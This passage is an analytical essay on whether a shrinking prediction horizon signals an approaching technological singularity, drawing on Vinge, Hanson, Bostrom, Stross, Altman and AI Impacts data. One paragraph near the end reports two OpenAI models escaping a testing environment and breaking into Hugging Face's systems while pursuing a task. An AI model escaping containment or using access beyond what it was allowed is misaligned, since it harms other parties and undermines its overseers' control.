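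According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, Popper had the main arguments by 1935, but at first he thought they showed only that historical prophecy was a poor method. He later decided that he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". This seems too strong. As Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out, it is true by definition that we don't yet know what people will only learn later. A professor could likewise tell his students that they can't answer the exam questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that surprising discoveries will probably keep coming, because they always have, but that conclusion comes from experience rather than logic.

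People can also foresee that something will exist without knowing how to make it. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television with no idea how to build a set. Popper himself allowed for some social prediction, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

The bigger problem with using the horizon as a gauge is that Popper's argument applied just as well in 1800 as it does now. The argument gives no reason for the horizon to shrink unless we also assume that discovery is speeding up.

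Suppose scientists make ten unforeseen discoveries a year that bear on some forecast, and each has a 1 percent chance of ruining it. The forecast has about an even chance of surviving 69 discoveries, because 0.99 to the 69th power is about one half. Scientists make that many discoveries in 6.9 years at ten a year, or in about three and a half years at twenty a year. This is a rate-limited horizon, with K equal to 69 discoveries.

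The calculation assumes that each discovery matters as much as the last. Hanson's 1998 comment on Vinge's essay gave a reason to doubt this. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, he argued, so later ones take more effort. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder too. Discoveries could likewise become less likely to upset forecasts. If they came twice as often but each was half as likely to upset a forecast, the horizon would stay the same.

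Discoveries also take time to have any effect. Finney (1998) expected laboratories to produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing forward while others resisted. Hanson answered that this was nothing new, since there have always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. Such a backlog makes forecasting easier. If an invention typically takes fifteen years to get from the laboratory into ordinary life, someone who follows laboratory research can foresee much of what is coming, no matter how many new ideas are waiting to be adopted.

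Popper's argument, combined with accelerating discovery, gives reasonable grounds to think that fast change shortens the prediction horizon. But ordinary exponential growth is enough to shorten it, even with no discontinuity ahead.

### Predicting smarter minds

Vinge's reason for expecting a wall does involve a discontinuity, the arrival of a new kind of mind. Yudkowsky (2007) divided thinking about the singularity into three schools and called Vinge's "Event Horizon". Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

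The argument for the strong claim, as steven0461 puts it in *Event Horizon Thesis*, is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be one yourself, and you aren't. This shows that we can't *always* predict what it would do. But a spectator who watches Deep Blue play an average club member can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win, even if she can't guess a single move. She only has to know that it is trying to win and is very good at chess. Likewise, steven0461 notes, anyone who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict that it would probably achieve them, without knowing how.

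That leaves the problem of finding out its goals. Bostrom took this up in his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He thought people were conflating three claims: that progress will become almost vertical, that superintelligence will arrive, and that what follows is unpredictable. He was not at all sure that the third followed from the other two. He called it a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not just that we have little of it so far. If that were so, trying to make the singularity go well would be pointless, because nobody could foresee the effects of their actions.

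Bostrom suggested that forecasters list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when a superintelligence is built, and ask what the world would look like if each were satisfied as fully as possible. He reasoned that the people who build the superintelligence can influence its values, and that its technology will give it great power to make the world fit them. He called this the "track hypothesis", since once history was on a track towards one of these outcomes, it would run to the end. He expected the superintelligence to colonize space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whatever its values.

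He admitted that it might be hard to compute, for example, which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in it would be like. He also made an exception for a superintelligence that got the wrong values by accident. This exception is large, because if the builders can't reliably choose its values, a forecaster who knows what they want still knows little about what they will get.

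Even if Bostrom was right, the forecasts he had in mind are about the distant future and the overall result. They would not help someone who wants to know the price of electricity five years after the singularity. So the horizon could collapse for the questions that most forecasters work on while some questions about the long-term outcome remained answerable.

Vinge suggested that posthumans would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly. People can think abstractly and have general language, so someone could explain to them a great deal about minds more capable than theirs. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson thought our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", without a sharp horizon.

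Finney accepted a similar comparison, between people and insects, but argued that it was less discouraging than it sounds. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps protect them from people who try to catch them, and lice and cockroaches thrive among us. So even if we are like ants to posthumans, we might still predict a few simple things about them.

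This reply is clever, but it leaves out how insects got their instincts. Natural selection shaped those instincts over enormous numbers of generations, and countless insects died in the process. People facing the first superintelligence would have no such history with it. The comparison suggests that simpler creatures can eventually adapt to smarter ones, but this is little help to a forecaster, who needs to be right before the smarter ones arrive.

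Vinge conceded a fair amount in his replies. The most common objection was now that superhumans would not be unknowable, whereas in his earlier conversations it had been that nobody could build a machine equal to a human. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones at least in general terms. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

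Vinge's intuition still favored the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In that view, a superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind, while it did a vast amount of its work unconsciously, as we already do much of ours.

Hanson wrote to the Extropians list that he was "mostly satisfied" that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", then turned to timing. He said most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine over the next billion years. Vinge expected superhuman AI within a few decades, and thought that a few years later it might have transformed itself and its world just as much. Hanson wanted an analysis that supported this. Nine days later he gave up, having decided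 that Vinge's concept was just that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were not part of it.

The only remaining part of the strong claim is the extra difficulty that Hanson had asked Leitl to justify. Forecasts that reach past the arrival of superhuman minds would be worse than others, by an unknown amount that varies with the question. The arrival would not affect forecasts that stop short of it.

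### What else shortens foresight

The computer scientist Nick Szabo has pointed out that if the singularity is a point past which we can't predict, then the stock market and most of the weather are already a kind of rolling singularity. He added that futurists have always been bad at prediction, so it is hard to see what is new about an unpredictable future.

A reader replied that people can predict plenty about both the stock market and the climate. Shares tend to rise over the long term, with occasional wild swings, and climate scientists' disagreements about future warming are within a few degrees. This is true, but it doesn't do much to support using the prediction horizon to measure how near a singularity is. People can't predict tomorrow's share prices, and they don't conclude from this that the stock market is about to end.

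Weather is a good example because greater intelligence would do little to extend the forecasts. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, illustrates this with a simple equation. Once a second, a computer squares an object's position in meters and subtracts 1.9 to get its new position. An object that starts at 0.5 jumps about in a pattern that never repeats. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting position is wrong by one ten-billionth of a meter, her forecast is off by more than 50 percent after 49 seconds. If she measures a million times more accurately, she gets 74 seconds. Even measuring down to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable length, would let her forecast only about three times as far ahead as her first measurement did. For local weather, the paper cites research that puts the limit at 15 or 16 days.

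So for chaotic processes, smarter forecasters would gain little of the extra foresight that Lorrey expected from amplified intelligence. The paper also concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. That doesn't follow, and one of the paper's own examples counts against it. When the chess program Stockfish examined about a billion positions, it was no more likely to choose the best move than when it examined about eight million. But as the paper also mentions, Stockfish lost heavily to AlphaZero, which used a neural network, so diminishing returns from one method didn't prevent a different method from doing much better.

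A defender of the gauge could object that the weather horizon has always been short, whereas the gauge depends on a horizon that shrinks. Another of Szabo's readers argued similarly that a person moved from 1600 to 1650 would have had fewer surprises than a person moved from 1960 to 2010. Someone else had earlier suggested that people at least have a general idea of what the world will be like. Szabo replied that few people in the early 1950s imagined life after the sexual revolution, two decades later, and that few in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read. He is right that enormous surprises have come without a singularity. But mass literacy took centuries and the sexual revolution took about twenty years, so his examples, if anything, fit the view that the horizon has been getting shorter.

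Even if the horizon has been shrinking, an approaching discontinuity is only one possible cause. Others are exponential growth and, as the science fiction writer Charles Stross has argued, political upheaval. Forecasters may also have moved on to harder questions. And people who read a forecast can act in ways that make it false. McDonough remarks that Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse gave capitalists a handbook for preventing it.

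Perhaps the most awkward possibility is that progress stalls. In his 1993 essay, Vinge described a future in which computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the complex design work needed to keep improving it, and no machine would ever "wake up". In his 1998 replies, he added "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a half-serious principle that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. On that principle, if a thousandfold increase in hardware power made programs one step better, the next step would require another thousandfold increase.

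In a world like that, forecasts that extended the old trends would be badly wrong at short lead times, and the measured horizon would shrink just as it would before a singularity. The length of the horizon would not be enough to tell the two cases apart, so a forecaster would also have to check whether the outcomes were above or below her forecasts.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives an idea of how much these rival causes matter. Write N for "a discontinuity is near" and E for "the horizon is short". Then

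P(N | E) = P(E | N)·P(N) / [P(E | N)·P(N) + P(E | not N)·P(not N)]

Suppose a forecaster at first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a discontinuity is near (the numbers here are invented). If one is near, she thinks a short horizon is 90 percent likely. If not, she thinks it is still 50 percent likely, because other things can shorten the horizon too. Imagine a thousand worlds. In 100 of them a discontinuity is near, and 90 of those have a short horizon. In the other 900 no discontinuity is near, but 450 of them also have a short horizon. So only 90 of the 540 worlds with a short horizon have a discontinuity coming, and she should raise her probability from 10 percent to about 17 percent when she learns that the horizon is short.

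The result depends heavily on how often the horizon is short for other reasons:

| Chance of a short horizon if a discontinuity is near | Chance of a short horizon if none is near | Probability that one is near, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

Ten reports of a short horizon may also be hardly stronger evidence than one if they come from futurists who all live through the same political turmoil and read the same technology news, because such reports are far from independent. With the figures of 90 and 50 percent, each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.8, so treating all ten as independent would wrongly raise the probability from 10 percent to about 98 percent.

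A long horizon would be stronger evidence against a nearby discontinuity than a short horizon would be for one. With the same figures, 10 of the 100 worlds with a discontinuity nearby have a long horizon, compared with 450 of the other 900, so finding a long horizon would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 2 percent. However, the 90 percent figure assumes that the horizon nearly always shortens well before a discontinuity arrives. If it often shortens only just before one arrives, a long horizon is not reassuring either.

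### Would the warning come in time?

Forecasters can't check a forecast until the date it is about, so a fixed date beyond which prediction fails would give them no warning. Suppose that date is 2030. In 2015 the horizon is fifteen years, but forecasts made that year about the years up to 2029 turn out as accurate as usual. The first failures appear only in 2030. If unpredictable minds were the only thing that shortened foresight, no record of past forecasts could reveal them in advance.

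With accelerating change, however, people could detect the shrinking horizon before the singularity. In the invented hyperbolic example, with a singularity in 2030, the horizon was twenty years in 1990 and ten years in 2010. People would learn the first figure in 2010, when the forecasts made in 1990 stopped working, and the second in 2020, ten years before the singularity. But exponential growth with no singularity would have produced the same two figures.

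The better people are at forecasting, the less warning they get from their failures. If the horizon is a fraction f of the time left, forecasts made D years before the singularity start to fail after fD years, which leaves (1 − f)D years of warning. If f is one half, forecasts made forty years ahead start to fail with twenty years to go. If better forecasting raises f to nine tenths, they start to fail with only four years to go.

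Past discontinuities ought to show whether foresight shortens beforehand. The largest collection is probably in *Discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 150 units at once, that would be a discontinuity of 150 years.

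The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred years. Ten events produced a jump of at least a hundred years that was also "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. The group chose areas where it thought progress might have been discontinuous, so the counts don't show how common such jumps are in technology as a whole. Grace (2020) cautioned in *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the project, that much of the data was somewhat unreliable and that the method required many judgment calls, but she expected the broad outlines to be correct.

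The ten robust cases count against the gauge. A jump counted as robust only if it departed from a trend that was clear beforehand, so someone extending that trend would have made reasonably good forecasts right up to the jump, with no gradual loss of foresight as a warning. AI Impacts lists 48 other events that broke from the estimated trend by at least ten years, but where the past trend was too unclear for the break to seem remarkable. Foresight may well have been poor before some of these. But forecasts of an erratic trend, like those of share prices, are poor all the time, so their poor quality doesn't indicate that a jump is near.

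These figures compare each jump with the earlier trend, not with what informed people expected. To test whether informed people's foresight shortened, someone would need to check whether predictions that scientists and engineers made in the decades before each jump had started to fail at shorter lead times. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the ten events.

Nuclear weapons are the most famous case. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that they raised explosive power per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence on this weak. Whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity may therefore depend on whether a forecaster cared about weight or cost.

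An expert on explosives who extended the old trend in 1935 would have been right for ten years and then wrong by a factor of thousands. Physicists, however, got a warning from a discovery. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and by August 1939 Albert Einstein had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. The first test came nearly six years later, in July 1945. On this question, at least, informed people could see further ahead as the discontinuity approached.

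Their forecasts about other matters may have been getting worse at the same time, but the record doesn't show it. Even if it did, the world war that began in September 1939 would have upset forecasts about nearly everything, whether or not anyone was working on a bomb.

Nuclear weapons also depend on a threshold. In a chain reaction, the splitting of one nucleus can cause others to split. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows explosively. Yudkowsky used this as a model for an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement to a mind leads to more than one further improvement of similar size.

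Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. When k is below 1, one improvement leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k), counting itself, which is two if k is 0.5, ten if k is 0.9 and a hundred if k is 0.99. When k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. People can notice improvements leading to more and more others if k rises gradually toward 1, but they would not get this warning if a single discovery took k from 0.5 to 1.5.

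Vinge thought the decisive step would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who took it. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He still expected symptoms of its approach, and in 1998 he proposed two new ones. Programmers of very large systems might give up strict, predictable engineering for methods closer to biology, so that within ten or fifteen years people would describe the most powerful systems as if they were animals. The most effective research organizations might no longer be short of scientists and engineers. He also repeated one from his 1993 essay, lasting unemployment caused by technology.

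These symptoms are changes in the things that would cause a singularity, or early effects of one, rather than a shortening of the prediction horizon. In that respect they are more like the splitting of uranium than a run of bad forecasts. Anyone who wants advance warning would probably do better to watch for such signs.

### Dating the singularity by trends

Kurzweil, the best-known person to have put a date on the singularity, did so by extrapolating trends. He holds that technological change is exponential and that whenever one technology reaches its limits, people invent another that keeps the trend going. From this he expects a singularity around 2045. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made detailed predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected that by 2099 humans and computers would have merged and people would live indefinitely.

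If there is a wall at 2045, the predictions for 2099 lie 54 years beyond it. Yudkowsky pointed out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict 2099 contradicts the strong claim of the Event Horizon school. It also contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up greatly once the minds doing the research run at transistor speed.

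Kurzweil can avoid the first contradiction, since he prefers to speak of a surge and doesn't believe in a wall. But people who take their date from Kurzweil and their wall from Vinge have to explain why trends reliable enough to fix the date stop being reliable just afterwards.

Vinge had an answer to this, because he thought the trends could hold until superhuman minds took over and would fail only then. In 1993, working mostly from the trend in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave definite years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Vinge could consistently extend a trend up to the singularity and no further. But the estimate of the time remaining then comes from the hardware trend, and anyone who cites that short time as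 further evidence that the singularity is near is counting the same trend twice.

Measuring the horizon independently, by checking old forecasts, avoids the double counting but still leaves the date hard to forecast. Suppose someone finds that the horizon is ten years and believes that it covers half of the time left. The singularity is then twenty years away, ten years further than she can forecast well. Different questions can have different horizons, and computing power may be foreseeable for decades even if its uses are not. In that case she should get her date from computing power, and the short horizon for its uses adds little. If she can't trust the computing trend either, she has to extrapolate the shrinkage of the horizon until it reaches zero, which is ten years beyond the range in which she has found her forecasts to be good.

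## Estimates of the distance and how they changed

People have been estimating how far ahead they can see since at least 1983, and at face value the distance has shrunk from about a century to a year or two. But the figures are impressions, since none of the speakers below got theirs by checking old forecasts. It therefore matters who gave each figure, what that person thought was unforeseeable, and why.

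### From a century to a year or two

Vinge gave the longest distance in 1983, when he remarked that a story set "more than a century hence" needed a nuclear war in between. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction transcribes him as saying that the writer needs the war "and progress enough so that the world remains intelligible". This wording makes little sense, and he presumably meant that the war would hold progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

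The century is a rough upper limit, and it applies to stories. Vinge didn't claim that he could foresee the world of 2080.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge placed even interplanetary empires beyond the prediction horizon, but he didn't say how many years away the horizon was. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, 12 to 37 years away. He also wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", so twenty years is probably a fair summary of his estimate.

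Vinge thought a new idea took eighteen months to reach the wider culture. This delay shows how quickly the public catches up with science fiction writers, who might still see decades ahead. It is easy to mistake for a prediction horizon, partly because he called it a "lead time".

In his 1997 book *The Spike*, Broderick expected a singularity "around 2050, or maybe even 2030". A year later, in his comment on Vinge's essay, he kept 2050 but moved the early date to 2020, so it was now 22 years away instead of 33. He admitted that estimates of the date, and even of how steeply the curve would rise, remained elusive.

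Two other remarks from the 1990s, Finney's "20-year prediction horizon" and Hillis's shrinking future, were about where people put their hopes and attention, so they don't belong with these estimates.

In the late 1990s, a technology columnist for The Independent wrote that for much of history people could make good guesses about a hundred years ahead, but that they could no longer reliably predict the future "even a few years ahead". The main example was a journey from San Francisco to Atlanta. Someone in 1700 would have guessed correctly that a traveler in 1800 would go by horse. Someone in 1800 would have guessed the same about 1900, and the columnist counted this as correct too. But someone in 1900 could hardly have foreseen the car, jet and automated tram that took the columnist there in eight hours.

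The second guess was wrong. A railroad had reached California from the eastern United States by 1869, so a traveler in 1900 would have gone by train. By this test, people in 1800 already couldn't see a hundred years ahead. Because each of the three guesses covers a century, the example can't show that the horizon has fallen to a few years.

The columnist's evidence for a short horizon came from computer companies. They were turning to just-in-time manufacturing because they couldn't foresee the market over the eighteen months or so it took to design and sell a new machine. But these companies were trying to forecast what customers and competitors would do. During the same years, chip designers could use Moore's law to predict, well over eighteen months in advance, roughly how many transistors would fit on a chip.

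The columnist also offered a mechanism, which is that hundreds of existing technologies can combine in millions or billions of ways, too many for anyone to examine. A hundred technologies, for instance, make 4,950 possible pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four. But most combinations are presumably useless, and a forecaster only has to find the few that people will want.

The shortest early estimate dates from October 2000, when Adrian Tymes wrote that his friends had given up on predicting even one or two years ahead. He mentioned them while discussing a future in which some people advance beyond everyone else's understanding. He called that scenario "but a major exaggeration" of the world he already faced.

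Sandberg replied that this was giving up rationality, and added that a singularity would make things unknowable only to people too far away from it. He also listed several reasons why people fail to understand what is coming. Some have their facts wrong, and others have never had the chance to ask questions. Harder cases are people whose preconceptions filter everything they hear, or who accept only sources that fit their values.

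Any of these could have affected Tymes's friends. If they were just badly informed, a better-informed person would have had a longer horizon in the same month. October 2000 was also a few months into the dot-com crash, which made it hard for people in technology to predict their own careers, regardless of what was happening to technology itself.

### Stross's percentages

Unusually, the British novelist Charles Stross put numbers on how much of the future he could foresee, and then revised them. He began in 2008 by complaining that it was "not currently possible to write near-future SF", a claim that Swann (2008) quotes and disputes in *According to Charlie Stross*. His main difficulty was the publishing schedule, because events can overtake a story before anyone reads it. Swann estimates that a novel takes at least two or three years to get from idea to print, and about four or five on average.

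io9's *Charles Stross Says You Can No Longer Write Near-Future Science Fiction* reproduces a thought experiment Stross used to illustrate this. A writer in 1986 describing the United States of 2019 would almost certainly have included a powerful Soviet Union. A writer in 1996 would have left it out and probably included the internet, but might well have missed a financial collapse on the scale of 1929. Stross said the 1996 version would in many ways be more accurate. We should expect this if forecasts get better as their date approaches, so the example is not evidence that foresight is getting worse.

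He feared that his next novel, a sequel to *Halting State* set in 2023, would be so dated that he would have to sell it as fantasy. Two years later, the British election of 2010 produced an unexpected coalition government and upset a near-future story he was writing. According to Futurismic's *The near future is not amenable to fiction writers*, this was the second time real events had done so. But when the sequel, *Rule 34*, came out in 2011, he thought he had, if anything, been too conservative. Google already had self-driving cars on the roads of Palo Alto, and police forces had drones.

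Swann, who also writes science fiction, thought that nothing had changed since the genre began. A writer looking ten years ahead in 1928 needed to foresee an economic collapse, the Dust Bowl and the rise of fascism. A writer in 1938 needed to foresee a world war and the collapse of the European empires, and one in 1948, television and the move to the suburbs. These examples are good evidence that ten-year surprises aren't new, but Swann chose them with hindsight and didn't count them, so they can't show whether surprises have become more common.

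Stross gave his percentages in a 2011 essay published by Orbit Books, *Rule 34 and the shape of things to come*. He wrote that about 90 percent of the world ten to twenty years ahead is already here, because people don't scrap all their buildings, cars and clothes whenever something new appears. Another 9 percent is new but easy to predict, such as flatter televisions and better cancer treatments. The last 1 percent is "utterly, incomprehensibly alien and unexpected", at least if you look more than five years ahead. For someone who traveled from 1994 to 2004, that 1 percent would have been the internet or the spread of mobile phones.

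Charles Stross made long-range forecasts despite his complaint about fiction. In about 2012 he published detailed predictions for 2032 and 2092 on subjects including energy, transport, medicine and space travel, as io9's *Charles Stross predicts the state of technology, prejudice, and sex* reported. A novelist has to commit to one version of the future and fill in its details, which is harder than describing the main trends.

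Political events then surprised him badly. In an article for Gizmodo, he called 2016 "the year in which global politics went nonlinear". He wrote that at the start of that year, the Republican Party had not foreseen its eventual presidential candidate, and very few informed commentators expected Britain to vote to leave the European Union.

Stross changed the percentages in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), a talk he gave at a hackers' conference in Leipzig in December 2017. He estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the world ten years ahead was already present, 15 percent was new but predictable, and 5 percent was unpredictable. In a 2019 talk at the University of Edinburgh, quoted in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he dated his original rule to about 2005 and suspected that the split had become 85, 10 and up to 5 percent.

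| Date of the estimate | Already here | New but predictable | Unexpected | Predictable share of what is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2005, repeated in 2011 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 2017 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| 2019 | 85% | 10% | up to 5% | 67% |

The last column follows from his figures, though he didn't calculate it. In the original version, a tenth of the world would be new, and he could foresee nine tenths of that. By 2019 he could foresee only two thirds of what would be new.

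These percentages describe a fixed lead time of about ten years, but they imply a prediction horizon if surprises accumulate steadily. Suppose a forecaster will tolerate failing to foresee 5 percent of the world. She can see about 51 years ahead if 1 percent of the world becomes unexpected every ten years, but only ten years ahead if 5 percent does. Whatever tolerance she chooses, her horizon falls to about a fifth of its former length.

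There are good reasons not to rely on this apparent dramatic decline. Stross qualified his estimates with "maybe" and "I suspect", and he never explained how to count a percentage of the world. Buildings and cars make up most of the part that is already here, and it isn't clear how to weigh a change of government against them. The two revisions also give different estimates of how much of the world will be new, although they are only two years apart.

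He may have been right, but he didn't think an approaching singularity was the cause. He dismissed that idea in the 2017 talk, calling transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and saying he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming any time soon. AI has advanced enormously since then, so this argument looks weaker now, but the causes he gave don't depend on it. He attributed the drop from 90 to 80 percent to the damage climate change does to infrastructure. His main example of a surprise was the Nazi revival of 2017, which nobody had expected in 2007. He blamed the political upheavals on corporate power and on a decision in the 1990s to pay for the web with advertising.

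In Edinburgh he gave a different reason: change was happening faster and bringing more surprises with every decade. This is closer to the view that a shrinking prediction horizon shows a singularity approaching. But he said the trend began with the industrial revolution, and so far it has continued for more than two centuries without reaching a singularity.

By January 2022 Stross no longer thought everything was getting harder to foresee. A forum discussion, *Charlie Stross predicts the future* (2022), summarizes a post in which he argued that some things were becoming easier to predict, usually because they followed a clear and unpleasant trend, while others were becoming harder. For example, he said people in 1929 could predict that France and Germany would clash again sooner or later, but not that the Second World War would break out on September 1, 1939.

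One participant in the discussion objected to treating COVID as a surprise, since the journalist Laurie Garrett had written in 1994 that a plague was inevitable. Another answered that the precise details were the surprise. Both have a point. It was possible to predict decades ahead that a pandemic would happen at some point, but not that one would begin in late 2019, and Stross's categories, including the unexpected 1 or 5 percent, don't specify which of these a forecaster has to get right.

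### Past the event horizon

The most recent statements come from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He went on to make predictions about the years ahead, which should be impossible if an event horizon is a boundary that nobody can see beyond. He thought that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights, that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He also expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

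The one thing he described as hard to imagine was what people would have discovered by 2035, ten years ahead. He suggested that they might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. His reason was that AI could speed up research, perhaps enough to do a decade's worth in a year or even a month. In the rate-limited model, someone who can foresee ten years of research at the old pace would then see only a year or a month ahead.

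Altman didn't draw that conclusion. He wrote near the end of the essay that most of the path ahead was "now lit" and that "the dark areas are receding fast", which describes a horizon moving away. He also thought that what OpenAI had achieved by 2025 would have sounded crazier to someone in 2020 than its predictions for 2030 sounded in 2025. He borrowed the language of the prediction wall, but he was mostly describing fast but foreseeable growth. OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding confident about where its technology is going.

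Altman went further in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on July 25, 2026. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The passage begins nearly seventeen minutes into the recording (Küstür, *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, 2026). Altman recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

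A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, also wrote "We are in the Singularity", replying to a post about recent AI advances, including this incident. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models had been trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, also argued that Altman was wrong.

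None of this was about how far ahead anyone can predict. If the singularity is the point where prediction fails, being in it means that distance has fallen to zero. But Altman predicted in the same interview that the result would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He also said he had been thinking about what comes next for the first time in more than a decade, so he was apparently looking further ahead than before.

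His remark makes more sense as a claim about a soft takeoff, which Vinge (2005) described in notes for a conference talk as a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. A hard takeoff might take less than a hundred hours and come without obvious warning. During a soft takeoff, people could reasonably disagree about whether the singularity was ten years away or had already begun, even if they agreed on what they could predict.

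### Do the estimates form one series?

The table gives the estimates in order, along with the last date that each speaker would have been able to foresee.

| Year | Speaker | What was hard to foresee | Distance | Last foreseeable date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Vinge | A future that readers could understand | At most about 100 years | About 2083 | Difficulties of science fiction writers |
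| 1993 | Vinge | A world with superhuman minds | 12 to 37 years | 2005 to 2030 | Trend in computer hardware |
| 1997 | Broderick | Future technologies, with confidence | 33 to 53 years | 2030 to 2050 | Accelerating technology |
| 1998 | Broderick | The same | 22 to 52 years | 2020 to 2050 | The same |
| Late 1990s | Columnist in The Independent | Technology | "A few years" | Early 2000s | Travel and the computer market |
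| 2000 | Tymes, about his friends | Personal lives and available technology | Less than 1 or 2 years | 2001 or 2002 | Conversations |
| 2008 | Stross | A believable setting for a novel | Less than 15 years | Before 2023 | Political and financial shocks |
| 2011 | Stross | The strangest 1 percent of the world | 5 years | 2016 | Rule of thumb |
| 2017 | Stross | The strangest 5 percent of the world | Less than 10 years | Before 2027 | Rule of thumb |
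| 2025 | Altman | Scientific discoveries | Less than 10 years | Before 2035 | Expected speedup of research |

Between 1983 and 2000, the stated distance fell from a hundred years to one or two. Someone who extended a straight line through those two figures would have predicted a singularity at about the start of 2001.

A real prediction horizon could not have fallen that fast. Suppose that in 1983 people could predict something accurately up to 2083. In 2000 they could have repeated the same forecasts, and would still have been able to see 83 years ahead. Old forecasts don't become less accurate because time has passed, so for a given question and a fixed tolerance, the horizon can shrink by at most one year per year. (If forecasts have to beat a baseline of "no change", it can shrink somewhat faster, because that baseline improves as the date gets closer.)

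The last foreseeable date should therefore stay the same or move later, but in the table it goes from about 2083 back to 2001 or 2002, and then forward to the 2020s and 2030s. The speakers were probably talking about different things, and some of them were probably also wrong about how far they could see. Vinge's two estimates concern much the same limit on foresight, and the second is so much shorter mainly because he had put a date on superhuman intelligence. Tymes's friends were thinking partly about their own lives, which nobody has ever been able to predict a century ahead.

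Estimates differ between writers about as much as they are supposed to have changed over time. Broderick and the columnist in The Independent both wrote about technology in general, within a few years of each other. Broderick thought confident prediction might last another thirty years or more, while the columnist thought it would last only a few. They wrote too close together for a trend in foresight to explain that difference.

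Even one person can give very different estimates on the same day. In Leipzig in 2017, Stross said it was "barely possible to anticipate trends from month to month", and then told his audience that 95 percent of the world of 2027 was either already there or predictable. Taken literally, the first statement implies a horizon of about a month and the second a horizon of ten years. They don't have to conflict, because most of the 95 percent consists of buildings, cars and people, and the trends he had in mind were probably in politics and on the internet. But if a list of estimates includes only one of the two statements, the choice determines whether it shows foresight collapsing in 2017.

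The decline probably also looks steeper because people surprised by events are more likely to write about prediction. A novelist whose plot has just been ruined by an election has a reason to write about how unpredictable the world has become. Someone whose ten-year forecast of chip prices was accurate has much less reason to write about it, and newspapers have little reason to print it.

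## How far ahead technology has proved foreseeable

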